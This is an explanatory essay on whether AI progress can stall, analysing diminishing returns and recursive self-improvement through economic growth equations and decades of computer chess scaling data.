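# Diminishing returns to compute and algorithms, and whether AI progress can stall

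## What does it mean for AI progress to stall, and why do diminishing returns matter?

AI systems have improved quickly for more than a decade, in large part because the companies that build them have used bigger computers, more data and more researchers. An input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less than the one before. If AI research has diminishing returns, progress might slow down or stop. But AI systems might also become good enough at AI research to keep progress going, or even speed it up.

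The argument for a speed-up goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption on which this argument most depends. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

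That thesis may be false, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to no more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a harsher version, although Yudkowsky defends the explosion. On many computing problems, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work *w* into improving itself would then get back only log(*w*), and reinvesting that return would give log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is 1,000, the natural logarithm gives 6.908 in the first round and 6.915 in both the second and third.

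Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself, but he doubts they will prevent an intelligence explosion. He argues that fairly small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences in what they build, and he compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with the average person. This is only one example, and Turing worked before anyone had made the easy discoveries in computing. The pessimists in Yudkowsky's account make the same point about the mathematician John von Neumann. They argue that a machine copy of him would do less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries are gone. The dispute is about quantities, so it needs terms precise enough to measure.

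### The inputs and how to measure them

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Better algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns, reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures this reduction, and it doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so algorithmic efficiency doubled about nine and a half times.

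Data is the text, code and exercises a model learns from. Better data also reduces the compute a model needs. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the compute. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency therefore include gains from data, and Ho suspects that data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

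*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab that uses five times as much compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has ten times the effective compute. This is a simplification, because some algorithmic improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

*Research effort* combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and the compute that both need for experiments. Compute for experiments is easy to overlook, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. To combine these inputs into one measure, they weight the growth of each by its share of spending. For example, if staff and compute for experiments each take half the budget, and staff grows by 2% while compute grows by 4%, research effort grows by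 3%.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more research effort raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) measures AI progress by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. The scale fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 166. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a model that scores 150 is not "15% more capable" than one that scores 130.

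The other common measure is the *time horizon*, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### Falling returns can hide behind exponential growth

"Diminishing returns" can mean that each equal addition of input yields less than the one before, or that each doubling does. If output is the square root of input, then inputs of 100, 200 and 300 give outputs of 10, 14.1 and 17.3. Equal additions yield less and less, but every doubling still multiplies output by 1.41. Returns to each doubling would be diminishing if, for example, successive doublings of compute raised a test score from 60 to 80 to 90 to 95. The claim that AI shows diminishing returns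 to each doubling is much stronger than the claim that it shows them to equal additions, which almost everyone accepts.

The weaker kind still allows rapid growth as long as the inputs grow rapidly. Suppose a research team needs 100 person-years of work to double algorithmic efficiency once, 200 to double it again, then 400, then 800. Each person-year achieves half as much as it did one doubling earlier. But if the team starts with 100 people and doubles in size every year, it still doubles efficiency every year. The rising difficulty would be visible in the team's size but not in the efficiency figures, which would show smooth exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where stable growth has required ever more research effort.

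Now suppose the team stops growing at 400 people. The next doubling needs 800 person-years and takes two years. The two after that take four years and eight years, so progress slows sharply but never quite stops.

Training compute differs from research because a discovery stays available to every later model, while each new training run needs its own compute. If companies stopped increasing the size of their training runs, any further improvement in new models would have to come from algorithms and data. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that works out to about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a company that multiplies its compute by ten every two years gains a steady 7.5 points a year from compute, even though each step costs far more than the last.

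Past diminishing returns justify predicting a stall only if we also expect inputs to grow too slowly to make up for them.

### Four possible outcomes

The table follows an imaginary measure of capability that starts at 100 and grows by 50% in the first year.

| Outcome | Growth rate after the first year | Level at the start and after one, two and three years |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Drops to zero | 100, 150, 150, 150 |
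| Slowing growth | Halves each year | 100, 150, 188, 211 |
| Steady exponential growth | Stays at 50% | 100, 150, 225, 338 |
| Acceleration | Rises by half each year | 100, 150, 263, 558 |

A *stall* is a lasting fall in the growth rate of AI capability. This includes slower growth and, in the extreme case, a halt, which requires something like a hard ceiling or an end to every source of improvement at once. Individual techniques do have ceilings. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations already use a chip at 50% of its capacity, so further work on them can at most double the speed.

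A company can speed up its progress for a while by spending more, so *self-sustaining acceleration* means that the growth rate rises as AI improves even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. With those inputs fixed, growth slows, holds steady or accelerates depending on whether the feedback from better AI to better AI research is below, at or above a threshold strength. Steady growth then requires the feedback to be exactly at the threshold, but it is ordinary when inputs are growing, as in the example of the research team above.

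Whether AI progress is stalling or accelerating depends on how capability is measured, so any claim about it needs to specify the measure. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so a constant gain in points per year counts as steady exponential growth. If the raw score is used instead, the same gains amount to a gradual slowdown in percentage terms.

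A claim that AI progress has stalled also has to specify which capability it covers. An AI system might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as much at the less tidy work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Why acceleration need not mean infinite growth

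Some versions of the argument predict infinite growth in finite time. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are programs, they speed up too, so the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physical law rules this out, but he sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near the physical limits. As he uses the term, an "intelligence explosion" can take machines far beyond human ability and then level off. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, so two authors can disagree about whether there will be an "intelligence explosion" while expecting much the same future.

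Acceleration can also end long before any physical limit. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI research reduces the compute needed for only one of them. As that process falls from 50 units to 25 to 12.5, the total falls from 100 to 75 to 62.5, but it can never go below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up while AI works on the parts it is good at, then stalls unless AI starts to improve the rest too. Phil Trammell described another possible limit in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI. Even with millions of automated researchers, someone or something has to divide the work among them, coordinate it and combine the results, and that may cap the pace of progress.

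### How fast the inputs and capabilities are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, while performance per dollar spent on chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. The highest ECI score has climbed 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Algorithmic efficiency gains are much less certain: Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Some inputs seem to be growing more slowly than before. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023, and Ho remarked in February 2026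 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Recent growth in training compute may therefore be slower than fivefold a year.

Epoch AI expects these trends to continue through 2030, but spending cannot grow this fast indefinitely. If spending per training run grew 3.5 times a year, it would rise from $1 billion today to more than $500 billion in five years. As long as people do the research, slower growth in budgets and staff should eventually slow progress, unless ideas become easier to find.

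That expectation became less certain once laboratories began to use AI in their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, though Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large any laboratory's share is. Such a laboratory has a source of research effort that improves as its models do. Philosophers considered for decades whether such a source could make up for outside inputs that have stopped growing, and researchers can now try to answer the question with measurements.

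## How strong must diminishing returns be to stop self-improvement?

Economists had an equation for progress that keeps getting harder well before anyone applied one to AI. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and it can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Several recent models of self-improving AI start from it. Let A stand for the level of technology and L for the number of researchers. Then

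increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here ^ means "to the power of", and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may work on the same idea, and big teams spend time on coordination, so twice as many researchers usually get less than twice as much done. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

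The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth each time technology doubles. If β is 2, they achieve a quarter.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls towards zero for any β above zero. The imaginary research team from the introduction, whose doublings took two, four and then eight years once it stopped hiring, corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 1. The growth rate holds steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the steady rate as λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, 6% more researchers each year would sustain 3% annual growth in technology.

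### Replacing the researchers with AI

Suppose that AI systems take over all the research on algorithms, and let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency. The amount of research labour then depends on how much compute the AI systems have, C, and on how efficiently they use it, so L = C × A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

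growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C is fixed because the company buys no more chips, each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Each doubling also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, and the threshold is r = 1. In words, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (The two definitions match exactly if λ is 1 or if research effort has been growing at a steady rate.)

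So self-improvement can continue without slowing down, even with diminishing returns. For any value of r, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, but each doubling also doubles the AI workforce. Progress therefore slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before. The research team needed exactly twice as much each time, so its r was 1. It slowed down because it stayed at 400 members. If they had been AI systems on a fixed stock of chips, their number would have doubled along with the research required, and every doubling would have taken the same amount of time.

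### How quickly progress slows down or speeds up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. A fixed stock of chips starts by running a single AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. All papers represent the same amount of progress. The AI researchers never get smarter, but they come to need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers.

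Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the slow version, and one and a half times as many in the fast version.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Slow version: papers needed | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Slow version: months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Fast version: papers needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Fast version: months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

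Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the fast one, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes 25% less time than the last. The times for all the doublings add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last (2, 4, 8), every doubling would take two months.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers share the work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. In the slow version, r is about 0.63, and in the fast version it is about 1.71.

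Eth and Davidson also consider a case in which AI has just automated all AI research and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Even with r at 0.7, efficiency would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this might be similar to how fast the best AI systems improve today, including gains from growing hardware. The second year would bring only about two more doublings. This would be a stall as defined in the introduction, since the growth rate keeps falling, but it would begin with a year of very fast progress by systems that can already do AI research on their own.

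The rule above assumes that λ is 1. More generally, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so two fields with the same r can accelerate at different rates. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses one estimate in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. (A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, the opposite of what Jones assumed.) With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Efficiency would have to double 8.5 times, or improve more than 350-fold, before its growth rate was ten times as high. If the first doubling took six months, all 8.5 would take a little under two years. So even with r above 1, people could have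 some time to notice the acceleration.

A period of steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the two are hard to separate for the economy as a whole. So even if historical data could show that r is above 1, they might not show how fast growth would accelerate.

### Can growth become infinite?

When r is above 1, the equation predicts infinite efficiency at a finite date. Probably nobody in the field expects this, and the usual explanation is that progress will hit a physical limit first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a different reason that applies even if AI can improve without limit.

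Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent on A in the equation for the yearly increase, where it equals 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 in the sense used here and 1.5 in Ord's. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they are different quantities, so a value of one should not be used in a formula written for the other.

Ord's argument is about the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, which he calls the *generation time*. The equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement in algorithms immediately produced better researchers. In practice, someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one.

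The "speed explosion" that Chalmers describes comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In his model, computing speed first doubles in two years, and each doubling halves the time the next one takes, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Solomonoff's model has no diminishing returns. Each doubling takes the same amount of work, so r is infinite and each doubling takes half as long as the last. As Ord points out, real chips have needed more and more labour and capital to keep improving. The model also depends on the generation time shrinking to zero. If designing and building a new generation of chips always takes at least three months, the doublings take two years, one year, six months, and then three months each. Progress speeds up for more than three years and then settles into ordinary exponential growth, with a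 sixteenfold improvement each year.

Even with a minimum generation time, growth can keep accelerating if each round brings a bigger percentage gain than the last. If each round takes a month and adds the square of the current level, a level of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after four months. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after one month. The version with monthly rounds never does, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord concludes that growth with a minimum generation time can be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite at a finite date.

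For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds have to shorten fast enough that their lengths have a finite sum, as Solomonoff's do. If the rounds take one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, their lengths approach zero, but the total time still grows without limit.

Eth and Davidson had considered a version of this problem, which is that training a frontier model can take months. They respond that AI companies could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If efficiency improved by a factor of 30, a company could make training three times faster, cutting a two-month run to about 20 days, and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. They also point out that long training runs are partly a choice, and that companies would have a strong reason to shorten them if models went out of date within weeks. They conclude that training time would probably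 delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

This seems right, but it does not reduce the generation time to zero. Ord notes that an AI system can already rewrite its own scaffold (the software that connects it to tools and organises its work) in seconds. However, he expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades.

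Ord finds it plausible that growth starts out exponential at human speed, accelerates while AI shortens the loop, continues exponentially at a higher speed, and then levels off as improvements run out.

Ord's result changes how to interpret an acceleration in AI progress, but not the condition for one. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the power-law equation would suggest that it was heading for infinity in a finite time. But it would never get there if its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. The result still offers little reassurance about safety. Ord says that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old speed.

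The same thing can happen without a minimum generation time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions an alternative to Jones's equation in which ideas do not get harder to find, but the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If C × A replaces the number of researchers, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so efficiency grows far faster than exponentially but is still finite at every date.

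### When AI does only part of the research

So far AI has done all of the research. In reality humans still do much of it, and experiments need compute of their own. A 1% improvement in algorithms may then add much less than 1% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues handle this with a condition that has three factors:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

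The second and third factors are elasticities. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

The condition follows from Jones's equation. If *e* is the second factor and *k* is the third, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by *k*%, which raises research effort by *e* × *k*% and the growth rate of efficiency by λ × *e* × *k*%. The same rise also makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. Progress accelerates if λ × *e* × *k* is greater than β. Dividing by β gives (λ/β) × *e* × *k* > 1, where λ/β, the first factor, is the same r as before.

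Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.2%. Multiplying 2 by 0.2 gives 0.4, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2.5. In Eth and Davidson's example, the same product is 1, because AI does all the work and the number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, which is why authors who imagine full automation discuss only r.

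The result does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. On a scale where capability moves twice as much, the third factor doubles and the second halves, so their product stays the same. This helps because there is no agreed way to quantify capability.

The second factor is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from what companies spend. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much extra AI labour would add to total research effort. With a share of 20%, 1% more AI labour adds about 0.2% to research effort. If we assume for simplicity that a 1% improvement in algorithms always gives 1% more AI labour, then r has to be above 5 when AI labour takes 20% of the budget and above 2 when it takes 50%.

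The loop can therefore get stronger because AI does more of the research, even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the product is still below 1 but rising. It may not reach r, partly because a fixed supply of compute for experiments could limit research however much AI labour there is.

All of this assumes that companies do not buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several research sectors and the wider economy. Better software can help design better chips, and higher output can pay for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, growth approaches infinity within six years when AI does all of the software research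 and only 5% of the work in other sectors.

An r below 1 for software would stop the loop that runs on a fixed supply of chips, but it would not by itself rule out acceleration through the wider economy. The wider loops need money and factories as well as algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower.

### What the models leave out

r cannot stay constant forever, although the simplest models treat it as a constant. There must be some limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do, and at that limit r is zero because more research would bring no improvement. An acceleration would continue only until r fell below 1.

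Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that the limit is just above the first AI systems that can automate AI research. Humans are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. Eth and Davidson also expect that training those AI systems will take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that much better algorithms are possible. But even if the limit is far away, algorithms could become so hard to improve that r drops below 1 early on. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that r may fall before full automation, and they infer that an acceleration is more likely if automation comes soon.

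Past data may also be a poor guide to the value of r after automation. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes what it calls the conventional model, which estimates r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, r is above 1. But that history comes from human researchers, who were far fewer than the millions of AI researchers that might replace them and who had more compute every year. If researchers in a very large workforce hinder each other more than those in a small one, both λ and r will be lower after automation.

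Ord accepts that an r above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is evidence against it. But he argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth can become infinite, because that depends on the whole future path of the feedback. He also notes that near the threshold a small difference in r leads to a completely different outcome, while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. We could therefore conclude very little from a measured r of 1.1 with a wide margin of error.

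The other big omission in the paper-writing example is the difference between efficiency and intelligence. AI progress in the example means that the same chips can run more copies of the same researcher. If that researcher cannot come up with a certain kind of idea, a thousand copies might not either. Outside the example, Eth and Davidson try to get around this by counting any gain in capability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. This lets r cover both kinds of progress, but it is very hard to estimate how many extra copies a new ability is worth.

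*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains from capability gains and gives each its own rate of return. Efficiency gains act like population growth for AI researchers, and capability gains let AI do work it could not do before. If only efficiency clears the threshold, growth slows as humans become the limiting factor. For example, if humans have to do a tenth of the work on each project and cannot do it any faster, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make research at most ten times faster. If efficiency falls short of the threshold, the number of AI researchers grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and growth fades however capable each researcher is.

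Ord views models based on efficiency more favourably. He treats them as roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better option. This conflicts with the objection from capability less than it seems to, because the models Ord has in mind begin with AI that already does research as well as humans do, so no remaining human task holds it back. The objection applies mainly before that point, or if AI matches humans only at the parts of research that are easy to test.

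That last possibility is serious. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off on problems without such a check. He argues that it is unclear whether even unlimited effective compute would let systems built and trained as they are today succeed at those problems.

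## What does computer chess show about returns to compute and to better programs?

Chess has one of the longest records of progress in AI. Alex Bernstein had a program playing full games on an IBM mainframe by 1957, and programmers have tested its successors against people and each other ever since. The rules determine who won, so chess avoids the problem of work that is hard to check. Chess also seems to show diminishing returns very clearly. Computers became exponentially faster for decades, while the ratings of chess programs rose roughly linearly.

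### Elo ratings

Those ratings use a system that Arpad Elo proposed for human players. A win is worth one point, and a draw is worth half a point to each side. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo formula gives an expected score of 64% for a player with a 100-point lead, 76% for 200 points and 91% for 400. Only the difference in ratings matters, so a 100-point lead gives the same expected score between two beginners as between two grandmasters.

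The best chess programs are now much stronger than the best human players. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882, from 2014, with the program Stockfish 13's rating of 3,547 in July 2021. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score about 2% of the points against it.

### How a chess program turns compute into strength

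A chess program searches possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Programmers measure the depth of this search in *plies*, where one ply is one move by one player. If each player always had 10 possible moves, looking four plies ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead, a million. Two extra plies would therefore take 100 times as much compute.

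The *branching factor* is the number by which the work multiplies with each extra ply. In chess, each player has 20 possible first moves, but programs save work by skipping moves that look unpromising or cannot affect the choice. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* gives programmer Ed Schröder's estimate that his program ProDeo has a branching factor of only about 2, so searching one ply deeper takes about twice as long.

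A better search method can make faster hardware more useful by lowering the branching factor. Ten times as much compute adds about three-quarters of a ply if the branching factor is 20, but more than three plies if it is 2. These plies are not quite equivalent, because a program that skips most moves can miss something important.

A program can also spend its compute on evaluating each position more carefully. Most programs balance the two, but AlphaZero, which DeepMind released in 2017, leans heavily towards evaluation. It uses a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself.

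### Does another ply always help as much as the last?

In 1982 Ken Thompson measured how much searching deeper improved the play of Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He made versions of Belle that differed only in how far they looked ahead, from three to eight plies. Each version played 20 games against the version that looked one ply further. The extra ply was worth 246 Elo points on average, with no sign of diminishing returns. If each extra ply took about five and a half times as much compute, this would be about 100 points per doubling of compute.

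A second experiment in 1983, with Joe Condon, covered 300 games at depths from four to nine plies. The average gain was 217 points per ply, with a slight hint of a decline from six plies onwards. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists five later experiments with other programs. Those that varied the depth also found gains of roughly 200 points per ply, and one, with a program called The Turk, showed hints of increasing returns.

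Heinz argues that all of these experiments had too few games to settle the question. Suppose the deeper-searching version scores 75% over 20 games. By Heinz's formula for the margin of error, its true expected score is between 56% and 94%, a lead of about 40 to 480 rating points. Over 1,000 games, the range narrows to about 170 to 220 points. Thompson's matches showed that looking further ahead helps a lot, but a halving of the benefit could easily have gone undetected.

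Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that extra plies already brought less and less in Othello and checkers, while a chess program that looked one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring roughly 80%. They argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs looking nine plies ahead or less make so many errors that the effect does not show up in the results.

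For example, suppose a program makes a serious mistake on one move in ten, and searching an extra ply prevents a fifth of these mistakes. Over a game of 60 moves, the number of mistakes falls from 6 to 4.8, which should win many games. If the program makes a serious mistake on only one move in 1,000, the number falls from 0.06 to 0.048. Either way, almost every game would contain no serious mistakes and end in a draw. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, therefore called the earlier results misleading and attributed them to properties of chess and chess programs.

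Heinz did not think this argument met rigorous statistical standards, and ran a much larger experiment. Versions of the commercial program Fritz 6 played 17,150 games at search depths from 5 to 12 plies, with 1,050 to 3,000 games per match. As depth increased, the version searching one ply deeper won fewer games and drew more, while its share of losses stayed about the same. The results showed diminishing returns to search depth with 95% confidence.

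Each extra ply multiplies the compute needed by roughly the same number, so Heinz found the stronger kind of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of compute yields less than the one before. The Chessprogramming wiki records an objection that comparing plies this way is unfair, because going from 5 plies to 6 increases depth by 20%, while going from 11 to 12 increases it by only 9%. That would matter if depth were the scarce input, but the scarce input is compute.

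Deeper searches still find new moves despite the decline. Heinz's program, DarkThought, still changed its choice of best move roughly 15% of the time at depths of up to 16 plies, though the new move is presumably often only a little better than the old one, or just as good. Guid and Bratko later tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the rate of diminishing returns also depends on how well the program evaluates positions, so there is no single rate for chess.

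### Sixty years of better hardware

Thompson, Ge and Manso collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and the computing power each one used. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year on average, while computing power grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher, or about 73 points per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned its hardware using a similar estimate of 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed.

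Thompson and colleagues found almost the same relationship in Go, at 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Go is much harder for a computer to search, with about 130,000 possible positions after one move by each player, compared with 400 in chess. They estimate that DeepMind's AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the champion Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov.

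In one study's chess data, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But the 88% may include gains from better programs, because programs and computers improved over the same decades, and a simple comparison of ratings with computing power attributes to hardware any improvement in programs that happened at the same time. Separating the two effects requires running a modern program on little compute, or an old one on a lot.

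### New programs on old computers

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured how a single chess program's strength falls as its compute is reduced. The program was Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016 and has a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware. Hippke made it play against copies of itself that had half as much time, and repeated this many times with less and less time. Hippke then worked out which old computers could have examined as many positions during a tournament game as Stockfish did at each level of compute.

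In an earlier version of the experiment, Stockfish 8 had an estimated rating of about 3,000 on a good home computer from 1997. It would have matched Kasparov on a 486 processor from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Hippke lists Stockfish 8 at about 6,200 positions per second on a Pentium from 1995, while Deep Blue examined 200 million per second, about 32,000 times as many.

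These results are estimates, because Hippke simulated the old computers by limiting the programs' time on new ones, and small errors can add up over a long chain of matches. But Hippke puts the gap at a factor of between 100 and 1,000 in compute, so only an enormous error would overturn the conclusion that programs improved a great deal. None of this improvement came from neural networks, since Stockfish only began using one to evaluate positions in version 12, in 2020.

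Older programs also play much better on modern computers, as Thompson and colleagues note, so both hardware and software matter. Faster hardware may also have helped programmers improve their programs. A programmer who can run only 20 test games cannot tell whether a change gained 50 rating points or lost 50, while one who can run thousands can find many small improvements. AI companies similarly need compute for experiments.

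The same kind of test can measure the effect of faster hardware on a fixed program. Hippke's comparison includes results for Houdini 3, a program from 2013, across eleven doublings of compute. The table shows four of those doublings. The last column gives how many points the faster version would score for each point it loses.

| Positions examined per move | Elo gain from the doubling | Expected score of the faster version | Points won per point lost |
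|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 85% | 5.7 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 77% | 3.3 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 | 61% | 1.6 |

Hippke found the same pattern in Stockfish 8, which gained only 14 points when its time doubled from 45 to 90 seconds. That match had just 100 games, so the estimate is very imprecise. The true gain could be as high as 80 points by Heinz's formula, although it overstates the uncertainty when most games are draws. Houdini's long series of declining gains is stronger evidence.

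Chess program ratings rose by a steady 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute over sixty years, even though each program gained less from each further doubling. This is probably because programmers kept replacing the programs with ones that started from a higher level and made better use of the same hardware. If so, the steady rise depended on progress in both compute and programs, and with faster computers alone, each tenfold increase would have added fewer points than the last.

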